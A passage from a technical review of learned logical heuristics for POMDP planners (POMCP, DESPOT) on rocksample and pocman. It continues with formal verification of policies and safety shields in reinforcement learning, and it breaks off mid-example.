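In POMCP, the learned rules improved the return about two thirds as much as the handwritten rule did, and they took less than half as long, 15.8 seconds per decision instead of 34.3. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8 points for the POMCP averages, but these are almost certainly standard errors, because a single rock can change the return by 10 points. If so, the learned rules' gain over plain POMCP is unlikely to be due to chance, and the handwritten rule's lead over them is probably real too.

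### DESPOT and the game of pocman

In DESPOT, the rules act as the default policy, which supplies the lower bound. How much this policy matters in rocksample depends on the upper bound. When DESPOT took its upper bound from the fully observed problem, it did well, and Meli and colleagues found little difference between learned and handwritten rules. When it had only the crude bound, the learned rules matched the handwritten ones on grids with four or eight rocks, while the policy "always move east" did much worse. The rules also helped AdaOPS a great deal when it lacked an informed upper bound, but they did not significantly change its returns when it had one.

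In pocman, neither learned nor handwritten heuristics made a significant difference to POMCP's performance. This was true in the 10 by 10 training maze, the 17 by 19 maze with four ghosts, and a harder version with less food and ghosts that always give chase. Meli and colleagues point out that pocman has only four actions, so a heuristic has less to rule out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Silver and Veness's agent also had four actions and their handwritten heuristic improved its score, although their game had different rewards.

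In DESPOT, the learned pocman rule seems far more useful. The table shows average returns with the crude upper bound. In the hard versions, 20% of cells contain food instead of 50%, and nearby ghosts always chase the agent.

| Default policy | 10 × 10 | 17 × 19 | 10 × 10, hard | 17 × 19, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 53.42 | 64.91 | 11.15 | 13.28 |
| Handwritten rule | 51.52 | 71.31 | 14.88 | 14.67 |
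| Trivial policy | 2.67 | −8.63 | 9.29 | −4.84 |

However, the trivial policy is a very weak baseline. It always moves north, as Veronese and colleagues explain in their later study of macro-actions, so the agent soon hits a wall and loses 100 points. The learned rule never recommends moving into a wall, which may account for much of its advantage. A default policy that moves at random while avoiding walls would be a better comparison, but neither study includes one.

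Meli and colleagues write that the learned rule is always significantly better than the trivial policy. But in the small hard maze, the learned rule scored 11.15 ± 3.17 and the trivial policy scored 9.29 ± 4.33, which is no evidence of a difference.

In pocman, a good upper bound did not make up for a bad default policy. The macro-action study tested the northbound policy with an informed upper bound, and the policy scored 35.56 in the small maze and 21.78 in the large one, compared with 55.64 and 67.08 for the learned rule.

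### A network that had to act alone

Meli and colleagues compared the rules with a recurrent network from *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022). The network compresses the history of actions and observations into a vector, which it uses to choose actions. Meli and colleagues trained it on 12 by 12 grids, once with four rocks and once with eight, because a trained network of this kind cannot handle a different number of rocks. Its return became stable after about 20,000 episodes, or 1.5 hours. Learning the rules took 1,000 runs and 0.3 hours, and the same rules work for any number of rocks.

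They then tested the network and the planners on larger grids. DESPOT with learned rules earned more than the network throughout. POMCP with learned rules also earned more when there were eight rocks. With four rocks, however, the network did better than POMCP with rules on grids of 18 by 18 or larger.

The comparison is unfair because the network acted alone, while the rules guided a search that could simulate the consequences of each action. Meli and colleagues partly acknowledge this, naming the planners' access to a model, "which is not available to a neural network", as one reason for the difference. But that limitation is specific to this experiment, since LeTS-Drive and BetaZero both put neural networks inside a planner.

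Search can improve scores a great deal. In Moss and colleagues' tests on the 20 by 20 grid, BetaZero scored more than six times as much as its policy network alone. A planner that combines rules with search could therefore beat a lone network by a wide margin even if the rules were a worse heuristic than the network. Meli and colleagues did not test their rules without search, which a fair comparison would require. The network's success on the larger grids with four rocks is more notable because it chose actions without a simulator.

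Search also slows decisions. On the 20 by 20 grid, BetaZero's network alone took 0.08 seconds per decision, and the full planner took 1.1 seconds. An agent with very little time might have to use the network alone, which would make the comparison with a planner irrelevant to it.

The figures for training effort are also hard to compare, because the rules needed fewer examples than the network but producing those examples took far more simulation. In each training run for the rules, POMCP ran 32,768 simulations before each of its roughly 17 actions. A thousand runs therefore involved more than 500 million simulations, while the network trained on 20,000 episodes.

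The training time is uncertain too. At about 1 second per decision, 17,000 decisions should take nearly five hours on a single processor core. Meli and colleagues report 12 minutes, so they presumably ran many episodes in parallel. The 0.3 hours for the rules and the 1.5 hours for the network may therefore have been measured on different amounts of hardware.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would keep the planner, the simulator and the time per decision the same and change only the heuristic. The planner could run without a heuristic, with the learned rules, with the handwritten rule, and with a network trained on the same 492 good runs from which ILASP learned. The network should receive the same named features as the rules, because otherwise a difference in performance might come from the features instead of the form of the heuristic. The time limit should include the time spent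 evaluating the heuristic, since both rules and networks slow down each simulation. It would also help to test the rules and the network without search.

Moss and colleagues ran part of such a test, comparing a planner that uses a neural heuristic with planners that use other heuristics or none. On the 20 by 20 grid, BetaZero scored 13.09, while POMCPOW, the relative of POMCP, scored 10.22 with hand-made heuristics and 4.03 without them. But BetaZero and POMCPOW also search differently, so the heuristic may not explain the whole difference. Moss and colleagues did not test logical rules. They mention the earlier version of the rule-learning method and object that people must define its features for each domain.

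BetaZero's score of 13.09 can't be meaningfully compared with the 13.99 that POMCP achieved with learned rules on a map of the same size, because the scores come from different studies. AdaOPS was tested in both studies with crude fixed bounds and 20 rocks on a 20 by 20 grid, and it scored 11.66 in Moss and colleagues' tests but 0.03 in Meli and colleagues'. Differences in settings can evidently change a score by more than 11 points, so the gap of less than one point between BetaZero and POMCP with rules doesn't show which plans better. BetaZero also took about 1 second per decision, while POMCP with rules took 16 seconds on a different machine.

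Both studies show that a learned heuristic can help a planner, but neither shows whether rules or networks help more. The training times suggest only that rules can be faster to learn once someone has supplied suitable features and a planner that already produces good runs.

### When the rules are poor

To test how much harm bad rules can do, Meli and colleagues generated another 1,000 rocksample runs with only 1,024 simulations per decision, a setting at which plain POMCP performs noticeably worse. ILASP learned worse rules from these runs. Under the new rules, every rock within two steps is a target, however unlikely it is to be valuable, and the rover should leave when it has sampled a quarter of the rocks and considers some rock at most 40% likely to be valuable.

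The rules also give no advice about a rock that the rover has reached but never checked, a gap the paper does not mention. They recommend checking a rock only if its probability is at most 40% and sampling it only if its probability is at least 70%, but every rock starts at 50%.

With soft guidance, POMCP with these rules did almost as well as plain POMCP, though it fell somewhat further behind on larger grids. Meli and colleagues then restricted the rollouts to recommended actions, and the returns collapsed even on small grids. The gap between 40% and 70% may help explain this. The planner keeps each rock's probability fixed during a simulation, so the restricted rollouts can't check or sample a rock that starts at 50%, and nothing in them indicates that the rock might be valuable.

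POMCP's convergence guarantee, which Meli and colleagues credit for the good result under soft guidance, can't explain the difference between the two versions. They pruned actions only from the rollouts, and Silver and Veness's convergence theorem holds for any rollout policy. The version that collapsed would also find the best action with unlimited simulations, but with 32,768 it was still far from that limit. Soft guidance probably helped because it kept the rollouts close to random ones, which are a mediocre guide but try every action.

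DESPOT was more vulnerable to the bad rules, which had a negligible effect with the informed upper bound but significantly reduced the return with the crude one. DESPOT's default policy follows only recommended actions, so bad rules lead directly to a poor lower bound.

In pocman, runs from the weaker planner produced exactly the same rule as before. The rule may be too short for the quality of the runs to affect it.

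### More training runs, worse advice

Meli and colleagues also tested rules learned from random subsets of the original 1,000 runs. On average, 41% of the conditions differed from those in the final set with 200 runs, 34% with 400, 17% with 600 and none with 800. But the planners' returns did not always rise with the number of runs. The rules from 400 runs guided POMCP better than those from 600, especially on large grids. In DESPOT with the crude upper bound, the rules from 600 runs did even worse than those from 200.

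Meli and colleagues attribute the lower return of the rule sets learned from 20% and 60% of the runs to the target rule in those sets, which sends the rover to worthless rocks. This is plausible, but the two sets share two other faults that the set from 40% lacks. Under the rules in both sets, the rover should drive south only if a target is exactly two rows away, and should leave as soon as it has sampled a quarter of the rocks. A reader can find all three faults in the rules, but to tell which of them lowered the return, someone would have to replace one rule at a time and run the planner again.

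The better set of rules is also odd, because it makes a rock a target only when the rover is already on it. These rules therefore never recommend driving towards a rock, and mainly cover when to check or sample the one at the rover's position. Their better results suggest that missing advice can harm a planner less than advice to visit worthless rocks.

The rules learned from 60% of the runs do especially poorly in DESPOT. Meli and colleagues suggest that these rules recommend too many checks. But the target and sampling rules in this set also contradict each other, so the set never recommends sampling, and DESPOT's default policy can never get any reward from a rock. The rules learned from 20% of the runs do allow sampling. The contradiction is therefore at least as good an explanation for the poor result as the extra checks.

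### Macro-actions

Veronese and colleagues compared their macro-actions with the earlier learned rules, the handwritten rules and plain POMCP. In rocksample with eight rocks, POMCP earned about as much reward with macro-actions as with the earlier rules, and almost as much as with the handwritten rule. It also took less time per decision. In DESPOT, replacing the earlier rules with macro-actions made little difference.

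The pocman results look better for macro-actions, but the larger of their two advantages is in doubt. In DESPOT with the informed upper bound, macro-actions scored 59.02 in the small maze, compared with 55.64 for the earlier rule and 52.37 for the handwritten one. In the hard version of that maze, macro-actions scored 21.21 and the earlier rule scored 6.71. However, Meli and colleagues had reported 17.56 for the earlier rule under what appear to be the same conditions. If that figure is right, the advantage is less than four points, and each score has an error of about four points. The handwritten rule's scores are identical in the two papers, so a general change in the game is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

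With the crude upper bound, the macro-actions were no better than the earlier rule in either hard maze, and the handwritten rule had the highest average in both. Veronese and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the recurrent network, but the network again had no planner, so the result has the same flaw.

### Rules as advice during training

The methods from 2026 use rules to help train a network, so their tests compare a network trained with advice from rules to one trained without it. Veronese and colleagues tested deep Q-learning with rules that other researchers had learned on small tasks, such as a 5 by 5 grid with one key for DoorKey. They compared three methods over five random seeds each: ordinary deep Q-learning, their own version with rules, and deep Q-learning with a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through subgoals and gives extra reward for reaching them.

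All three methods did about equally well on an 8 by 8 grid with one key. With two or four keys, the version with rules achieved more than twice the return of ordinary deep Q-learning. It was also the only method with an acceptable return on 16 by 16 grids with one or two keys. Veronese and colleagues left out the 16 by 16 grid with four keys because every method did poorly there. The rules increased training time by at most about 5%.

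These results may overstate the benefit, because the team tuned ordinary deep Q-learning only on the easier tasks and kept the same settings for the harder ones. Avoiding new tuning was one of their aims, but retuning the network for the harder tasks might reduce the difference. The return also depended on the parameter ρ, which sets the weight of the actions the rules recommend. A value of 0.8 worked well. At 0.5, recommended and other actions have equal weight, so the advice has no effect. Values close to 1 also lowered the return, since rules from a small grid do not always suit a large one.

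Murari and colleagues found that the best way to give advice depends on the task. They tested their two variants against a reward machine and ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training method they extend. In DoorKey on a 16 by 16 grid with four keys, only the variant that raises the probabilities of recommended actions, trained for up to 100 million steps, came close to the best possible return.

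In OfficeWorld, a simulated office where the agent fetches coffee and mail or visits rooms in a given order, that variant learned fastest at first, but on the harder tasks it levelled off early. The variant that adds an extra term to the training objective learned more slowly but ended with the highest returns, even in the task of delivering both coffee and mail, where the rules covered only the coffee.

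The extra term hurt performance in WaterWorld, where the agent moves a ball through a box of bouncing coloured balls and has to touch the colours in a set order. The rules covered only the sequence from red to green. When the agent also had to touch blue and then cyan, the variant with the extra term did worse than ordinary PPO, and the variant that changes the probabilities did best. Murari and colleagues suggest that the extra term restricted exploration too much early in training. The term can only strengthen successful behaviour that the agent has already found, which is rare when the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence.

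WaterWorld is the only one of these tasks not set on a grid, and its rules were used as advice for a network rather than as a planner's heuristic. The planning experiments of 2024 and 2025 used only rocksample and pocman. All these studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Verona, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat them. Meli and colleagues have published their code, which would make this easier. They expect robots to be a harder test, because a robot's task definition may be incomplete and lack some of the features the rules need.

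## Can a learned policy be proved safe before it is used?

In their first experiments, Meli and colleagues ran each planner 50 times at every setting, which is enough to compare average returns but not to rule out rare accidents. A policy that caused an accident in one run out of 17 would still complete 50 runs without one about 5% of the time. A proof can give the exact probability of an accident instead of an estimate from sample runs, but it requires a model of the task and a policy that a program can analyse. Whether a program can analyse a policy depends more on how the policy stores information about the past than on how readable it is.

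### From a policy to a Markov chain

A POMDP does not specify which actions to take. Once a policy specifies them, the policy and the model together form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A model checker, such as Storm or PRISM, builds this chain and computes the probability that it ever reaches a bad state.

If the policy has a memory, the chain's state has to include it. The memory of a finite-state controller is always in one of a few nodes, and a table gives the action and the next node for each combination of node and observation. For a model in state s and a controller in node n, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of moving to state s′ and node n′ as

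P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s, a, s′)

Here z is the observation in state s, δ gives the probability that the controller chooses action a, and η gives the probability that it moves to node n′. A model with 1,000 states and a controller with three nodes produce a chain of at most 3,000 states, with one linear equation for each state. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the time to solve these equations grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the controller.

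Suppose a rover checks one rock from a fixed distance, where its sensor is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. Its controller tracks the lead, which is the number of "good" readings minus the number of "bad" ones. The rover samples the rock when the lead reaches 2, leaves when it reaches −2, and otherwise checks again. The controller therefore needs three nodes, for leads of −1, 0 and 1.

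If the rock is worthless, each reading is good with probability 0.2. Let x₀, x₁ and x₋₁ be the probabilities that the rover eventually samples the rock, starting from a lead of 0, 1 and −1. Then

x₀ = 0.2 · x₁ + 0.8 · x₋₁

x₁ = 0.2 + 0.8 · x₀

x₋₁ = 0.2 · x₀

The 0.2 in the second equation is not multiplied by an unknown because one more good reading leads straight to sampling. Substituting the last two equations into the first gives x₀ = 0.04 + 0.32 · x₀, so x₀ = 0.04/0.68 = 1/17, or about 5.9%. The 0.32 is the probability that the first two readings cancel out and return the controller to its starting node. Similarly, the average number of readings n satisfies n = 2 + 0.32 · n, so n is about 2.9.

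By symmetry, the rover also misses a valuable rock with probability 1/17. An engineer who finds this risk too high can require a lead of three, which lowers it to 1/65 (1.5%) but raises the average number of readings to about 4.8.

### Why memory matters more than opacity

The same calculation works for a neural network without memory, if the network takes the state as input and the model has finitely many states. A program runs the network on every state that the agent can reach and enters the resulting actions in the chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes such a method, which works for any memoryless policy and does not require translating the network's weights into constraints for a solver. The resulting probability is exact for the model, although the network is no easier to interpret.

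This calculation does not work for a recurrent network, because its memory is a vector of real numbers. After two readings that cancel out, the vector may not return to its earlier value, so we cannot write an equation like x₀ = 0.04 + 0.32 · x₀. A program would have to follow every sequence of readings separately. There are 1,024 sequences of ten readings and more than a billion sequences of thirty.

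Hudák and colleagues therefore estimate the value of a recurrent network from 512 simulated runs. If the true risk is 5.9%, a risk estimate from that many runs has a standard error of about one percentage point. Rare accidents require many more simulated runs. To conclude with 95% confidence that an accident happens in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer would need about three million runs without an accident.

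A policy that takes the belief as input is an intermediate case. In the example, two readings that cancel out return the belief to 50%, so the policy would choose the same action as before. But if the rover moves between checks, the readings differ in accuracy, and nearly every sequence leads to a new belief. The rules that ILASP learned for rocksample have the same problem because they also depend on the belief. To check them as a policy, someone would also have to specify what the rover does when several rules apply or none does.

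### Proving properties of the network itself

One way to avoid checking every input separately is to reason about whole sets of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about whole runs. A proof about a single decision shows that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within the range of the noise.

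A solver can look for an input that violates the property. Many networks consist of units of the form max(0, x), each of which has two cases, so the number of combinations can double with every unit. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases quickly. Other tools compute bounds on the output, which is faster but may be inconclusive. Suppose that a rover is far from a rock and must not try to sample it. Let p be the probability that the rock is valuable, and suppose the network chooses sampling only if s = h₁ − h₂ exceeds 1, where

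h₁ = max(0, 2p), h₂ = max(0, 2p − 0.5)

The value of s never exceeds 0.5, but a program that bounds the two units separately for p between 0 and 1 can show only that s is at most 2, because h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0. To tighten this bound, the program splits the range in half. For p up to 0.5, h₁ is at most 1, so s is at most 1. For p above 0.5, the bound is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is still too high, so the program splits this half again. The bound is then 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 between 0.5 and 0.75, and 2 − 1 = 1 between 0.75 and 1, which completes the proof. With 20 inputs, splitting every range in half once would create more than a million pieces. Modern verifiers use tighter bounds and choose their splits carefully, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case.

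A proof of this kind covers only one decision. Marzari and colleagues explain that a policy can satisfy such a property at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors add up. A proof about whole runs also has to model how each action changes the state.

Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks whether a neural network policy is safe by grouping states. People supply predicates, which are statements such as "the robot is at most two cells from the wall". States that satisfy the same predicates form a group. A solver then links one group to another if, in some state of the first group, the network might choose an action that leads to the second. If no chain of links connects the starting states to an unsafe group, the network is safe in the model. Such a chain may be a false alarm, because the agent may enter a group in a different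 state from the one where the next link starts.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that this method worked better than an abstraction that ignores the policy and could handle more problems than explicit enumeration. However, the method requires the network's weights and a formal model of the task, and most of its optimisations work only for units that compute max(0, x). It also treats every outcome of an action as possible, whatever its probability. The rover in the example could never pass such a test, because two wrong readings in a row are always possible.

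*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) bounds the risk of using neural networks to advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The method divides the possible situations into cells, and a network verifier determines which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell. A second program then computes the highest probability of reaching a bad cell, assuming the network always gives the worst of these advisories. The resulting upper bound applies to the network itself rather than to a simpler model of it. The networks have only four inputs, which keeps the number of cells manageable. With ten slices per input, four inputs make 10,000 cells, but twenty would make 10²⁰.

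Some networks choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes lower and upper bounds on these probabilities for each region of states, then follows the regions for a fixed number of steps. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) also proves safety for a limited time. It replaces the curved functions in a system's equations of motion with straight-line bounds that a network verifier can process.

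Proofs about whole runs are still rare. Only three of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare in their 2026 survey analyze more than one step, and two of those give only probabilistic guarantees. Most of the tools handle ordinary layered networks and image networks. Marzari and colleagues list one method for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and class it as not yet ready for reinforcement learning policies.

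### Certificates

A certificate turns a claim about a whole run into a condition on single steps. For the rover and the worthless rock, let V = 4^d, where d is the lead. The average value of V after the next reading is

0.2 · 4^(d+1) + 0.8 · 4^(d−1) = 4^d

so V does not rise on average. It starts at 1 and is at least 16 whenever the lead is two or more. A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average can reach 16 times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/16. The rover therefore samples a worthless rock with a probability of at most 6.25%, slightly more than the exact 5.9%.

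This argument assumes only that the controller never samples with a lead of less than two. It therefore applies to any policy with that property, including a recurrent network whose memory nobody can interpret. An engineer would still have to prove that the network has the property.

For most tasks, nobody knows a formula like 4^d, so researchers train a second neural network to compute V. A verifier then has to show that the step condition holds in every relevant state. For systems without randomness, control theorists use similar functions: Lyapunov functions to show that a system settles down, and barrier functions to show that it stays within a safe region. When outcomes are random, the verifier also has to bound an average over everything that could happen next. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The verifier can check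 single steps instead of long runs, but it has to analyse two networks instead of one.

### Distilling a network into a tree

Engineers can also replace the network with something easier to check, such as a decision tree trained to imitate it. Saulières lists VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues, among the methods that do this. A common weakness of imitation is that a tree trained only on the network's own runs gets no examples of the situations that follow the tree's mistakes. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the same states, and trains a new tree on the larger set of examples. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action loses more reward. For example, sampling a rock that is only 5% likely to be valuable loses 9 points on average, so a state where the rover stands on such a rock gets a high weight. A state where the rover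 chooses between two equally good routes gets almost no weight.

Each leaf of the finished tree recommends one action for a simple region of states, such as those where p is at most 0.4 and the distance is at least 2. A solver can check these regions one by one. The resulting proof applies to the tree, so it guarantees the agent's safety only if the agent uses the tree.

A safety proof for a policy that imitates a neural network guarantees little about the network unless the two almost always choose the same action. If they disagree with probability at most q at each step, their risks of an accident over T steps differ by at most T · q. With 1% disagreement and 100 steps, the difference could be as large as 100 percentage points, so the proof guarantees nothing about the network. With 0.01% disagreement, it is at most one percentage point, but q is usually estimated from simulations. *An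 Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids the problem by keeping the network and running it alongside a verified program that takes over when the network would leave the safe region.

A tree can also become very large. The tool dtControl 2 turns a finished policy into a tree that copies it exactly, because missing a single crucial case could make the controller incorrect. Its successor, *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), lets the tree deviate from the policy as long as the tree's value stays within a chosen distance ε of the optimum. The resulting trees are orders of magnitude smaller.

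*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for the best tree of a given depth. In a small maze where the robot sometimes slips, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four levels of decisions. A tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps. The paper's tool, dtPAYNT, also reduced a tree for a model with 1.5 million states from 236 decisions to 22, with a loss of less than 1%. Both tools assume that the agent sees the full state.

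In another model, with about a million states, dtControl produced a tree with 393,000 decisions. The tree was too large for a person to read, and a model checker could have analysed the original table of actions just as well, so the symbolic form gained nothing. The tree was this large because it exactly reproduced a needlessly complicated policy for a simple task. dtPAYNT found an equally good policy that needs no decisions. It takes the same action wherever that action is available and chooses at random elsewhere.

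### Controllers extracted from recurrent networks

When the state is hidden, the distilled policy usually needs a memory. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracts a finite-state controller from a recurrent network by adding a small layer that the memory vector has to pass through. Each unit in this layer can output only −1, 0 or 1, so three units allow at most 27 different memories. The researchers run the modified network in simulation and record how its memory changes. Each memory that occurs becomes a node of the controller, which PRISM then checks.

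If the controller fails, the program identifies the states and nodes responsible and measures how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly random choices suggest that the network has had too little training in these situations, so the program trains it more on them. Definite but bad choices suggest that the controller needs more memory. In one example, an agent must reach a goal with at least 90% probability but cannot tell three positions apart. A controller with one node that always moves up succeeds only a third of the time. Its choice isn't random, so the program adds a second node, and a controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

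On a navigation task with 160,000 states, this method produced a nine-node controller that reaches its target without hitting an obstacle 98% of the time. The procedure took about 2.3 hours. PRISM's POMDP solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. An earlier method from *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) relied on hand-designed memory structures, which could fail badly on larger tasks. On a 25 by 25 grid, its controller had an expected cost of 531, compared with 35 for the extracted controller.

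Carr and colleagues write that their controllers are within 2% of the optimum, but their results do not fully support this. In a 5 by 5 grid, the controller's cost was 5.91, about 9% higher than the 5.42 achieved by a standard solver. In one of the mazes, the controller's cost was 13.29, about 10% higher than the solver's 12.04.

Hudák and colleagues apply the idea to larger models. They train a recurrent network for about 23 minutes, then extract a controller in another two to eight minutes. In one of their two extraction methods, a second network, whose memory can only be in one of a fixed number of nodes, learns to imitate the first. A program then feeds the second network every combination of node and observation and records the results in a table.

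The table below compares these controllers with SAYNT, a solver that builds controllers from the model without a neural network and had 30 minutes per task. Higher values are better, and those in the last three rows are probabilities of success. The recurrent network's values are estimates from simulation, while the values in the other two columns are verified.

| Task | States | SAYNT | Recurrent network | Extracted controller, 3 nodes |
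|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Extraction lost little performance, and the controllers clearly beat SAYNT on the large models. On rocks-16, the network had already learned a worse policy than SAYNT's, so a faithful copy could not do well either. A verified policy need not be safe, since the model checker established that the drone controller succeeds only 58% of the time.

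A controller with three nodes can still be too large for anyone to understand by reading it. The evade task has about 158,000 different observations, so the controller's table may contain up to 474,000 entries. A model checker can process a table of that size.

### Searching for a small controller directly

If the agent will use only the controller, researchers can search for one without first training a network. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) do this with a tool called PAYNT in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*. One of their examples is a maze with 11 positions and six observations. A two-node controller has 12 combinations of node and observation, each with four actions and two possible next nodes, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, such controllers.

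PAYNT can rule out a whole set of controllers without testing each one. It first lets the agent act differently in positions that look the same, which makes the problem easy to solve. No controller in the set can do better than the best policy for this easier problem, so if that policy's value is too low, PAYNT discards the whole set. If the policy happens to choose the same action in all positions that look alike, it is the best controller in the set. Otherwise, PAYNT splits the set at an observation where the policy's actions conflict and repeats the process for each part.

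In the maze, the agent must move right in one position and left in another that looks the same, so no controller with a single node works. PAYNT adds memory where such conflicts matter most. After two additions, it found a controller that reaches the goal in 7.17 steps on average, and more memory could not improve it.

In a drone task, PAYNT found a controller with a 97% success rate in about ten minutes, while Storm's belief-based method reached 92% after 32 minutes. PAYNT did badly on a rock-sampling model with 6,553 states, where its controller had an expected cost of 42, compared with 20 for Storm's. The model has about 1,600 observations, and every additional observation multiplies the number of possible controllers.

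*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) lets users add further requirements, such as that the policy must fit into a small decision tree. A logic solver fixes a few choices at a time, and Storm computes the best value still possible. In the paper's example, a beetle on a coloured grid must move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour. If the beetle cannot reach its target once the solver has fixed the directions for yellow, red and blue, the solver rejects all the remaining options for green at once. The method can find the smallest tree that meets a requirement, or prove that no tree of a given size does. It can also require the same action in states that look alike, which covers POMDP policies without memory.

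Chakraborty and colleagues start from a planner instead. Their program queries DESPOT for its action after various histories and builds a small controller that chooses the same actions. Storm then computes the probability that this controller avoids all bad states. If the probability is too low, Storm returns histories that end in bad states, and the program looks for the point where the controller departed from DESPOT's choice, corrects the controller there and repeats the check. In a small example, a robot sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with 90% probability. A controller with four nodes gets the robot through three moves to a safe area with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, so it would meet a 70% requirement but not an 80% one.

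This procedure needs only the planner's actions, so it could be used with a planner that relies on a neural network or learned rules. The proof would cover the final controller, and the quality of the heuristic would affect only whether the program finds a good controller. The program is certain to find one if the planner's policy is safe enough and needs only a finite memory.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that planning with hidden states is undecidable over an infinite horizon, so every method for this problem is incomplete. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy stays safe forever with more than the required probability, then some finite-state controller does too. A search through larger and larger controllers will therefore find one if it exists, but may never end if none does.

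### When the model is wrong

Like the guarantees for planners, these proofs depend on the accuracy of the model. If the rover's sensor is right only 70% of the time instead of 80%, its risk of sampling a worthless rock rises from 5.9% to 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. The calculation also assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If something about a rock causes the same wrong reading every time, a second check adds no information, and the rover samples 20% of worthless rocks. The equations are correct in each case, but the model checker cannot determine which case applies to the real rover.

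Hudák and colleagues reduce this dependence by verifying a controller on every model in a list. After each round of training, they extract a controller, use PAYNT to find the model on which it does worst, and add that model to the training set. In a drone task with 3,200 variants, the controllers' worst-case success rate averaged 59%, compared with 1% for an earlier method. In a small rover task with 6,000 variants, the earlier method did slightly better.

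The worst-case figure holds only for models on the list. An engineer could list sensor models with accuracies from 70% to 90% and obtain a proof that covers each of them. But if all of these models assume independent errors, the proof does not cover a sensor that repeats its errors.

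## Can logical rules keep an agent safe while it acts?

A shield checks each action just before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. For some safety rules, this avoids the need for a proof about the whole policy. Such a proof has to cover everything the agent might do, so a recurrent network usually has to be replaced by a small controller before a model checker can analyse it. With a shield, the proof covers only the shield and a model of the world, so the agent can keep its network even if nobody understands how it works.

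### Working backwards from danger

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent learns when to open and close the inflow valve to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

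The shield has to act before the tank is almost full. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close the valve again, and the tank would reach its limit. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, all 3 could drain away before it can open the valve again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

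A program finds these limits by treating the problem as a game. The agent chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent chooses any flow that the model allows. The program starts with all the states that break no rule. It then removes every state from which the opponent can force the tank out of the set, whatever valve setting the agent chooses, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The agent can stay safe forever from any state that remains, and the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is one of these states. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

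The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the rule in either case, whatever learning method it uses. They also prove that the shield interferes no more than necessary, since it blocks an action only if some world that fits the model could then force a violation.

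Both proofs assume that the real world fits the model. If water flows out of the tank faster than the model allows, the construction counts the game as won for the agent. The shield then permits every action from then on, although an engineer would want an alarm. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but think it is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are unsafe.

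In tests, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall when it had a shield, but was still hitting walls at the end of training without one. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as it did without the shield. But the shield had no rule about the objects the submarine must dodge or destroy, so it gave no protection against them.

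### Hidden hazards

The tank's controller can read the water level. When part of the state is hidden, the shield has to work with what the agent could know. Suppose a rover has to cross this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | start | slope | pit? | exit |
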